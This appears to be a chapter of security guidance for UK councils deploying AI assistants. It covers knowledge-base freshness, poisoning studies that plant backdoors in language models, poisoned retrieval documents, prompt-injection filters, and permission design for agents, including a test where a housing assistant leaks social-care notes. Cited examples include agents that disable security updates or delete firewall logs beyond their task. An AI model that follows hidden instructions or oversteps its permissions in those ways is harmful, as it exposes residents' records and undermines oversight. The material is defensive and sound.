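Suppose a council raised the income limit for its hardship payment from £18,500 to £20,000 in April. In May, a tester poses as a resident who earns £19,200 and has £3,000 saved. The council's AI assistant replies that she earns too much. A real resident given this answer might not apply, and the council would not find out.

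The testers see in the log that the assistant retrieved the new web page and a leaflet from last year, both undated. They ask the question 20 times and get the wrong answer nine times. After removing the leaflet from the test copy, they get 20 right answers. The model had received two conflicting official documents, with nothing to show which was current, so the team records the cause as a data problem.

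Deleting the leaflet corrects this answer, but other documents may contain the same mistake. The team searches the knowledge base for "18,500" and finds the old limit in a list of common questions and in the Polish translation of the payment page. A search only for copies of the leaflet would have missed both.

To stop the fault from returning next April, the council gives every page an owner and an expiry date. Pages about the hardship payment expire on 31 March. Software reminds the owner and a deputy four weeks earlier, and one of them must confirm the page or replace it. If neither does, the assistant stops searching the page and refers questions about the payment to the call centre.

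Checking a collection of 600 pages once a year, at five minutes a page, would take 50 hours. The council could reduce this by setting a one-year expiry date for pages with amounts, deadlines or eligibility rules, and a three-year date for the rest. Expiry dates will not catch a mid-year change, so whoever approves a new limit should also have to confirm that the pages match it.

The question then joins the regression set. The testers add a resident who earns £18,000, who qualifies under both limits, and one who earns £20,500, who qualifies under neither. These show whether the assistant now tells everyone to apply. The testers ask each question five times. If a fault appears in nine of 20 replies, asking once would miss it more than half the time, but asking five times would miss it only about 5% of the time. When the limit next changes, they will need a new income between the old and new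 limits, since £19,200 may no longer fall between them.

### Matching checks to findings

An expiry date is a check on freshness. Other findings call for other checks.

| Check | Example | Finding it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Only pages from the council and named partners enter the knowledge base | The assistant quoted a consultant's report as policy |
| Format | The form rejects words in the income box | The system read a missing income as zero |
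| Range | An officer looks at any house extension over 20 metres long | Software read 4.5 metres on a drawing as 45 |
| Freshness | Pages leave the search on their expiry date | The assistant quoted last year's limit |
| Duplication | Software lists pages that cover the same payment | Two pages gave different limits |
| Approval | An officer signs off each page before the assistant can search it | Residents received a draft policy as if it were final |
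| Tamper detection | Software checks whether a page has changed since its approval | Somebody altered a fee without permission |
| Drift | Staff compare this month's questions with those in the test set | Accuracy fell after the council introduced a new charge |

*AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by six government agencies from four countries, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), covers many of these checks. Its main intended readers include defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, and some of its advice, such as using certified storage devices, may be more than a small council needs. But its advice on tracking where data comes from and who changed it suits a council of any size.

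Training data matters most when a council builds its own system, for example to sort benefit applications. Past decisions may follow rules that no longer apply, so a model trained on them can learn last year's threshold even if no document states it. Staff would have to relabel or remove the old cases and retrain the model, because deleting an outdated leaflet would not correct it. The NSA also advises keeping training and test data separate. If the same application appears in both, the model may get it right by memorising it, which would make the system look more accurate than it is.

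The NSA recommends cryptographic hashes and digital signatures for documents in a knowledge base. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing even one character produces a different code. A signature shows who approved a version. Together they can reveal whether a page has changed since an officer approved it, but not whether it was correct at the time.

Hashes are particularly useful for material from outside the council. The NSA warns that some large training datasets are lists of links to other people's websites, and that anyone who buys an expired web address can change the content at that link. For one dataset, buying enough addresses to do damage could cost as little as $60. A money-advice assistant that copies pages from local charities faces the same risk on a smaller scale when a charity closes and its web address expires. The council can store a hash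 of each page and have a person check any changed page before the assistant uses it.

Checks on residents' messages and files need more caution, because people have good reasons to send unusual things. Software can limit file types and sizes, and flag impossible dates. If testing finds that uploads can carry hidden instructions, software can also compare the text it extracts with the text visible on the page and show the officer any difference. Removing duplicates makes sense for policy pages but could do harm with planning objections, because the officer needs to know if 40 neighbours submitted the same letter.

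Output checks can catch errors that other checks missed. Software could hold back any reply containing an amount that is not in a table of current rates. This would have stopped the £18,500 answer on the first day, but it would not stop a reply that gave a listed figure for the wrong payment. A similar check could remove links to websites the council has not approved, which would address findings like the fake login screen in the legal assistant Vincent. The NSA advises treating an AI system's output as at least as sensitive as the data that went into it, so a summary of a confidential file should stay confidential even if it names nobody.

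The NSA suggests using the speed of a change to tell drift from an attack, because gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be poisoning. This is a weak guide for councils. Many benefit rates and charges change on a single day in April, so a sudden fall in accuracy that week probably has an innocent cause. An attacker who alters one page about one payment might barely affect overall accuracy. Councils would learn more by checking which pages changed just before the answers did, and who changed them.

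### Poisoned training data

Councils can do little to check the training data of the models they buy, and poisoning it takes surprisingly few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere reported the largest poisoning experiments so far. They trained 72 models from scratch and planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

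The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Spot checks are very unlikely to catch so small a share of poisoned documents. If clean and poisoned documents were about the same length, a random sample of 10,000 would have less than a 2% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones.

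Anthropic cautions that these were simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a backdoor planted in 0.1% of the initial training data survived later training on clean data in a 4-billion-parameter agent. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), later training on clean data switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on selected examples. The results are compatible, because the backdoors were planted at different stages and did different things, but a council cannot assume that later training has made a model safe.

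All these researchers poisoned their own models, so their results do not show how many commercial models have backdoors. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a council's accuracy tests would be unlikely to find a backdoor.

The NSA recommends asking the developer to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material. A council should ask for this, but a developer that has barely checked its data could truthfully say it knows of none. It is more useful to ask how the developer filtered the data and what tests it ran. The answers may still be unsatisfactory, so the council also needs to limit what a compromised system can do.

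A council that fine-tunes a model on its own examples can do much more to validate its data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that taught a model to refuse harmful requests made a backdoor work more than 90% of the time. Staff could read a dataset of that size in a few weeks and record who supplied each example.

### Poisoned knowledge bases

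An attacker can poison a knowledge base without touching the model. In *PoisonedRAG*, the first study of this attack, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five false texts per question to a collection of about 2.68 million, and on one set of questions the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The size of the collection offered little protection because the model reads only the few passages that the search retrieves.

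Korn then limited the attack to one false document per question, written to make the genuine sources look unreliable. The simplest design gave the false answer to 81.9% of the questions it had previously got right. The rate was 43.8% for an agent that could search again before answering and 24.4% for a design that worked through whole articles in stages. All three used the same model and answered about 92% of questions correctly without the attack, so an accuracy test would not have shown this difference.

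The third design typically had about 2,600 passages instead of ten, so Korn could not tell whether it reasoned better about the conflict or whether the genuine passages outnumbered the false one. A fourth design, in which copies of the model debated the passages, gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack, though Korn's version differed from the original. Retesting after a design change therefore needs to include ordinary questions as well as attacks.

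Even the best of these designs gave the false answer to nearly a quarter of the questions, so it is safer to keep false pages out. This is easier for councils than for AI developers, because officers can approve 600 web pages one at a time, while nobody can read the billions of words in a model's training data. The approval check should cover edits as well as new pages, and someone other than the page's writer should carry it out.

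### Why checks miss hostile meaning

A document could say "From 1 April, households with savings of up to £8,000 can apply" when the real limit is £5,000. The sentence is clear and topical, with a valid date and a plausible amount, so nothing in its wording shows that it is false. Software can find the error only by comparing the sentence with a trusted record of the council's decision. *RAGSentinel* (2026) argues more generally that attackers write poisoned documents to look relevant, fluent and plausible, so a defence that examines only the text relies on material the attacker controls.

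Hidden instructions are almost as hard to recognise. An architect might write to ask the council to disregard the earlier drawings and treat the new ones as final, and an attacker might use almost the same words to make an assistant ignore a neighbour's objection. Whether the request is legitimate depends on who sent it and what they are entitled to ask for. A filter that checks only the wording cannot reliably tell these requests apart, and if the filter is a language model, the attacker can try to manipulate it too.

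Commercial and open filters make very different errors when guessing whether a message is an attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two filters built specifically to detect prompt injection. ProtectAI's wrongly flagged only 4.2% of harmless messages but caught 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless messages. A supplier could truthfully describe either filter as good by quoting only the better of its two figures.

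A good test score may not last. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), attackers who adapted to published defences got past most of them, and the defences that held up tended to rely on things an attacker cannot easily change, such as where a text came from. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their product reduces it.

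### The cost of false alarms

Filters can still be useful. ChatAmsterdam uses two, according to its September 2025 entry in the Algorithm Register. The city's own filter checks for sensitive data and ethnic profiling, while one from Microsoft, which provides the model, looks for dangerous or unethical content, such as discrimination, suicide or abuse. The city also stores every message and reviews it by hand.

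The entry does not list prompt injection as something either filter looks for. Both filters address findings about what staff type, but a planning assistant would also need a filter for text that strangers upload. Because the two filters look for different things, the total number of false alarms is close to the sum of each filter's.

Hostile messages are rare, so even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an assistant receives 20,000 messages, of which 20 are hostile. A filter that catches 95% of attacks will catch 19. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 19,980 messages, it will raise about 200 false alarms, so about 9% of its 219 alarms will be real. An officer who spends three minutes on each alarm would need about 11 hours to check them all, and might dismiss a hostile message after reading many harmless ones.

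A perfect catch rate would stop only one more attack, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would spare the officer about 180 false alarms. At the rates in *When Benchmarks Lie*, real filters would do far worse than this hypothetical one. ProtectAI's would raise about 840 false alarms and, if the 20 attacks were indirect injections, catch one or two of them. Deepset's would probably catch all 20 but flag more than 16,000 harmless messages. Those rates come from a research collection, so a council's own would differ.

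If the filter blocks messages automatically, its false alarms affect residents instead of the officer. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with a score above 0.98 on a standard measure still blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. They chose the prompts to provoke mistakes, so the rate in normal use should be much lower. But some residents do write about such subjects. For example, someone who may be about to lose money to a scam could paste in a suspicious text message to ask whether the council sent it, and the filter could mistake this for an attack.

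A council should therefore run a new filter silently for a month before letting it block anything. As with an automated grader, officers should read everything it flags and a sample of the rest. If the filter flags ten of 1,000 harmless messages, its actual false alarm rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%, or between 100 and 370 false alarms in the example above.

Officers can also look for patterns across messages. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed attempts to use the assistant's tools may be an early warning. Five alarms from one account in an hour deserve more attention than five from different residents over a week.

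Harmless messages that the filter flagged belong in the regression set too, with personal details removed. Otherwise, each time a new attack gets through, staff may tighten the filter without noticing how many more residents it blocks.

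## How should findings change access control?

A filter that catches 95% of attacks still misses one in 20, and the damage then depends on what the assistant has permission to do. Access control, the rules for what each person or program may read, change or send, therefore has to work even when an attacker has manipulated the model's output. David C advises designers to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that applies the same rule regardless of how the text is worded. For example, if the planning assistant's account does not have permission to delete cases, an applicant's statement cannot cause it to delete one.

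Tight permissions also limit the harm an agent can do when nobody is attacking. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a system running as much as possible and might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. An agent without permission to change the update settings could not make that mistake.

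The voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, requires organisations to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of each. The European standard based on the code, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), repeats this provision word for word. Both documents apply it to organisations that deploy a system as well as to its developers, so a council that follows either one cannot leave permissions entirely to its supplier. But the provision is a single sentence, and councils need more detailed guidance to put it into practice.

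### Whose permissions does the assistant use?

Some AI assistants for staff search with the permissions of the employee who asks the question. Others search through a single account that can read everything any employee might need. This second design is easier to install. The table compares the two designs in an invented council.

| Person | Records at risk if the assistant uses the employee's permissions | Further records at risk if it uses one broad account |
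|---|---|---|
| Repairs officer | Tenancy and repair files for one area | Other areas' files, social-care notes and staff records |
| Social worker | Notes on their own cases | Colleagues' cases, perhaps including a neighbour's |
| Personnel manager | Staff records | Tenants' files and social-care notes |
| Intruder with the repairs officer's password | The repairs officer's files | Everything the assistant can search |
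| Stranger whose hidden text the assistant reads | Whatever the employee using it can open, if the text can get it sent out | Everything the assistant can search, on the same condition |

The Australian Signals Directorate gives a smaller example of the broad design, in which a calendar bot can see everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking.

Limiting an assistant to the employee's own permissions does not stop every attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats the user's access rights as an upper limit and recommends reducing them further for the assistant. In its example of a booking assistant, this limit stops a dishonest user from looking up a colleague's appointments, but it does not stop an attack hidden in a calendar entry that somebody else wrote. Such an attack could use any of the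 employee's access that the assistant has, so a chief executive's assistant is a more valuable target than a repairs officer's.

An assistant can also expose old mistakes in file permissions. A folder of disciplinary letters may have been open to all staff for years without anyone finding it, until an employee asks the assistant a question and its search retrieves one of the letters. A council should look for files that too many people can open before it turns the assistant on.

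Residents have no staff permissions, so a public chatbot should search only public pages and, after a resident logs in, that resident's own record. Software should lock each logged-in session to the resident's identity so that the model cannot switch to another person's record.

### A housing assistant that reveals social-care notes

Suppose a council's housing department has an AI assistant that answers officers' questions about tenancies and repairs. In a test copy filled with invented records, a tester uses a repairs officer's account to ask what they should know before visiting a flat. The assistant replies that social workers are investigating an injury to a child there.

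The tester then tries to open the original note in the social-care system with the same account and is denied access, so the officer's own permissions are correct. The search log shows that the assistant retrieved the note through a single account with broad access. Two years earlier, a project team had given that account access to both departments' files for a report on families facing eviction, and nobody had removed that access. The software had also copied the text of the notes into the assistant's search index without the rules about who could read it.

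The assistant had instructions not to discuss social care. Over 200 test questions, the search retrieved a social-care passage 46 times, but only 11 replies revealed anything from one. The instruction worked in the other 35 cases, so a short test that checked only the replies could easily have missed the fault.

The council first builds separate indexes for housing and social care, and gives the housing assistant an account that can open only the housing index. It deletes the copied notes from the old index. It also checks the live assistant's logs, because it may have to report a data breach if officers have seen real notes.

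Separate indexes are not enough within the housing department, where a repairs officer has no reason to read homelessness files. So the council also enforces each user's permissions at the point of search. Every passage carries a list of the groups that may open the original document. When an officer asks a question, the search software removes the passages that officer may not read and then ranks the rest. Ranking first would give worse answers, because if the software picked the ten closest passages and then removed eight, the model would have only two left. In either order, the model never receives the forbidden text, so no prompt can make the model reveal it.

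For the retest, the team puts 60 invented social-care notes in the test copy, each with a made-up surname.

| Account | What it should not retrieve | Result of 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs officer | Social-care notes and homelessness files | None retrieved |
| Housing manager | Social-care notes | None retrieved |
| Officer who left the homelessness team that morning | Social-care notes and homelessness files | Homelessness files retrieved for 14 questions |
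| Social worker, using a separate social-care assistant | Other social workers' cases | None retrieved, and the worker's own cases still appear |

The officer who changed teams could still find the files because the software updated its group lists only overnight. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about outdated permissions like this and recommends checking authorisation at every request. The council changes the software to check the staff directory each time someone asks a question, and the next retest finds no outdated permissions.

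The testers count what the search retrieves as well as what the assistant writes. They also use the housing assistant's account to try to open the social-care index directly. Being denied access is better evidence than 200 replies that reveal no social-care data, because it does not depend on how the testers worded their questions. The testers keep the invented notes in the test copy, because a social worker who found one in the live system might try to find a child who does not exist.

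Some social-care information will remain in the housing index because officers have pasted it into tenancy notes. The permissions on those notes are correct, so the new checks will not catch it. Staff have to search for likely phrases, such as "child protection plan", and move what they find.

Repairs officers may still need to know that a visit could be dangerous. The council adds a "visit in pairs" field to the housing system, which social workers can set without giving a reason. Officers then know to bring a colleague but can't see the family's history.

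### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

The planning assistant has access to private data, reads text written by strangers and can send information out. An assistant with all three can leak records to an outsider, as EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed.

Text in an application could trick the council's AI assistant into emailing private information to an outsider. Any one of three changes would block this attack. The council could let the assistant see only the public part of an application, keep applicants' text away from it, or make officers send every email themselves. If testing finds such an attack, the council should change the assistant's permissions, even if the attack succeeded only once in 500 attempts.

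Besides email, data can leak through links that carry it in their addresses and through images that contact an outside server as soon as they appear, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out. A council should set the software that displays replies to remove such links and images unless they lead to approved sites. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends blocking an agent's network connections by default and allowing only those it needs, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

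Restricting an assistant to a list of approved recipients does not stop it from sending them information they should not see. An applicant is an approved recipient for their own case, so hidden text in their statement could make the assistant send them a neighbour's confidential complaint. The assistant that writes to applicants should therefore not be able to read complaints.

Splitting the work between several agents does not help if they pass text to each other freely. One agent might read applicants' files and confidential complaints but have no email access, while another can use email and trusts whatever the first sends it. Together they have the same three abilities as the original assistant.

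Stopping an assistant from sending information can close a route for leaks, but it does not prevent other harms. The assistant could still follow instructions in hidden text and mark a neighbour's objection as dealt with.

### Designs for agents that read strangers' text

David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, a planning applicant can upload documents and check the progress of their own case, so an assistant reading the applicant's statement should be able to do only those two things.

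Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a similar principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees, and the table applies them to council work.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker could still do | What the council loses |
|---|---|---|---|
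| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Trigger a listed action at the wrong time | Any request that is not on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its steps before it opens any files | Change the content of an email already in the plan | Tasks whose next step depends on what a file contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Distort the answer about their own document | Comparisons that need the full text of several documents |
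| Dual model | One model reads untrusted text but has no tools, while another has tools but never sees the text | Plant false statements in the text that the first model produces | Simplicity, because ordinary software has to pass material between the two |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program before it sees the data | Change the data that the program handles | Freedom to change course halfway through |
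| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message after turning it into a database query | Influence the query | Replies that reflect how the user put the question |

Map-reduce is a suitable fix for the fault that remained in the invented finding PA-07, where the summary still sometimes left out a neighbour's objection. In this design, a separate copy of the model would read each document without seeing the others. Ordinary software would then list the results by document name and count the objections. Hidden text in the applicant's statement could distort the entry for that statement but could not remove the entry for the neighbour's objection.

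Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support these designs with ten worked examples rather than measured attacks, and they recommend combining designs because no single one is likely to be enough. They also doubt that anyone can reliably secure a general-purpose agent with current language models. A council is well placed to accept that limit because it usually wants an agent for one service and can list the steps involved.

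### Reading, changing and sending

Least privilege for an agent begins with separate accounts for reading and writing. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. A staff member without special rights asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. If it had been able to write only to the update folders, it could not have deleted them.

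The table sets out possible rules for the planning assistant.

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Search policies and read public documents | Automatic, through an account that cannot change anything |
| Acknowledge an application | Automatic, with a fixed template sent to the address on the case |
| Mark an application as "awaiting documents" | Automatic, and an officer can undo it |
| Send any other letter or email | An officer approves the exact text, recipient and attachments |
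| Change an objection, delete a record or alter its own permissions | The assistant's account has no right to do this |

The agent also needs its own identity. If it acts under an officer's name, nobody reading the log can tell whether the officer or the agent closed a case.

Credentials, the digital keys that prove an agent's identity, should expire quickly. A key stolen at a random moment will work for another six months on average if it lasts a year, but for only seven and a half minutes if it lasts 15 minutes. Turner reports that the NCSC also suggests having a separate program add the key to each request, so that the agent never sees it. Neither measure helps if an attacker manipulates the agent during its normal work, because the agent's requests will still carry a valid key.

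Instructions to the model cannot replace these limits. During a long task, software may condense earlier text to save space, and the NCSC warns that this can remove an important restriction.

### Human approval

The UK government's AI playbook for public bodies (2025) calls for people to validate high-risk decisions that AI influences. For chatbots, which have to reply at once, it accepts human control at other stages, such as testing before launch and regular checks afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate says designers or operators should decide which of an AI agent's actions need human approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could try to manipulate it into treating a harmful action as routine.

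An approver needs to see the action itself. If the model writes the description on the approval screen, an attacker who controls the model can make a harmful email sound harmless. Ordinary software should show the recipient, the full text and the attachments. It should also remove invisible characters, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that these can carry hidden data past a careful reader.

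Approval becomes unreliable when an officer has too many requests to check. Suppose the planning assistant sends 120 emails a day. At 30 seconds each, approving them all would take an hour, and after several weeks without a bad one the officer might stop reading them. If 105 of the emails are fixed acknowledgements that need no approval, the officer can spend two minutes on each of the other 15 and finish in half an hour.

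If an organisation relies on human oversight, DSIT requires it to verify the technical measures that support that oversight. A council can do this by mixing harmful requests into the approval queue of a test copy of the system. If officers approve six of 40 harmful requests, the miss rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 30%. That rate may be acceptable for a wrongly worded letter, but not for the release of a confidential complaint.

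Approval also depends on who is at work. Bruno Bossola, chief technology officer of the software security company Meterian, suggests testing the check when the usual reviewer is away. The person covering receives an AI summary with a plausible omission and has to identify what is missing using the records they would normally have. If checking takes more time than the team has, he recommends narrowing the system's role. In the Local Government Association's 2025 survey, 52% of responding councils called staff capacity a barrier to using AI, though only a third of councils responded.

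### Logs and the off switch

DSIT and ETSI require organisations that run AI systems to log what the system and its users do. The agent should not be able to write to those logs, or an attacker could use the agent to erase evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it. A housing assistant's logs will contain tenants' details, so they need access rules as strict as those for the original files.

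Closing an agent's window may not stop it. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model. A council should also cancel the agent's credentials and clear any queued actions. If an agent changes five records a minute and staff need 40 minutes to find someone who can stop it, they will have 200 changes to check.

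The council should therefore decide before launch who can shut the agent down, as the NCSC advises, according to CyberMaterial. It should also rehearse the shutdown, including restoring the records to their earlier state and running the service without the agent for a morning. Until the rehearsal succeeds, it makes sense to run the agent only in office hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC's August 2026 advice on agents is interim and that formal guidance will replace it, so councils should expect some details to change.

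### The cost of tighter access

Tighter permissions make an assistant less useful, and the council should measure by how much. It can ask the assistant the same ordinary questions before and after the change. If the housing assistant's score falls from 139 correct answers out of 150 to 128, staff should look at the 11 extra failures. Some may come from files with the wrong access list, which staff can correct. Others may show that officers need records the new permissions block. If the council ignores that need, officers may paste the records into a personal chatbot account, where the council has no control over them.

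Old case systems are a harder problem because some can only let an account read everything or change everything. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that the National Audit Office had found at least 228 old IT systems in UK central departments, and that the government did not know how vulnerable they were to attack. That count excludes councils, so it does not show how many old systems they have.

A council can sometimes put a barrier in front of an old system. If an assistant only needs to read records, the council can export the few fields it needs to a separate database each night, although the information may then be a day out of date. If an agent needs to change records, the council can build a small program that accepts only certain requests, such as marking a case as "awaiting documents". The program holds the old system's powerful password so that the agent doesn't have to. Somebody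 has to maintain and secure the program, which may cost more than the agent saves. If so, officers should keep making the changes themselves.

### When the supplier controls the settings

Jones Walker advises local governments to check which access controls they have and how they are configured, rather than rely on a product's "enterprise" label. Bossola suggests asking the supplier what a feature can access, whether it can act on that information, and how to disable it while keeping essential services running. The council can then test the supplier's answers using invented records.

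Even if the supplier will not change the product's settings, the council usually controls the account through which the product reaches council data. It can limit that account to a single folder of approved documents, remove its permission to change records, and leave email and calendars disconnected. This works less well when the supplier stores the data on its own servers, as many housing and social-care suppliers do. The council then depends on the supplier to separate the records, and should turn the AI feature off until a retest confirms that they are separate. The contract should give the council the right to test the product and disable features.

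### When to withdraw a system

Some findings call for removing one function. If the planning assistant searches well but sometimes emails the wrong person, the council can take away its email account and keep the search.

The council should withdraw the whole system if it cannot narrow the access that makes a serious harm possible. Examples include a housing assistant whose supplier insists on a single account for housing and social care, and an agent whose actions nobody can reconstruct from the logs. According to DIGIT, the NCSC advised in May 2026 that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does.

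The Australian Signals Directorate goes further and recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Read strictly, this would rule out any agent that acts on housing or social-care records, however carefully a council sets its permissions. That seems right for now where an action could lead to someone losing their home or expose a family's history. The recommendation still allows assistants that search and draft while an officer takes the action. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is necessary, since dropping a pointless form letter carries less risk than automating it.

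When a council withdraws a system, it has to remove the system from officers' screens, cancel its accounts and keep the logs until any investigation ends. DSIT's code also requires the council to delete the system's data and settings securely. A search index left on a supplier's server would still contain every tenancy file that the assistant had copied.
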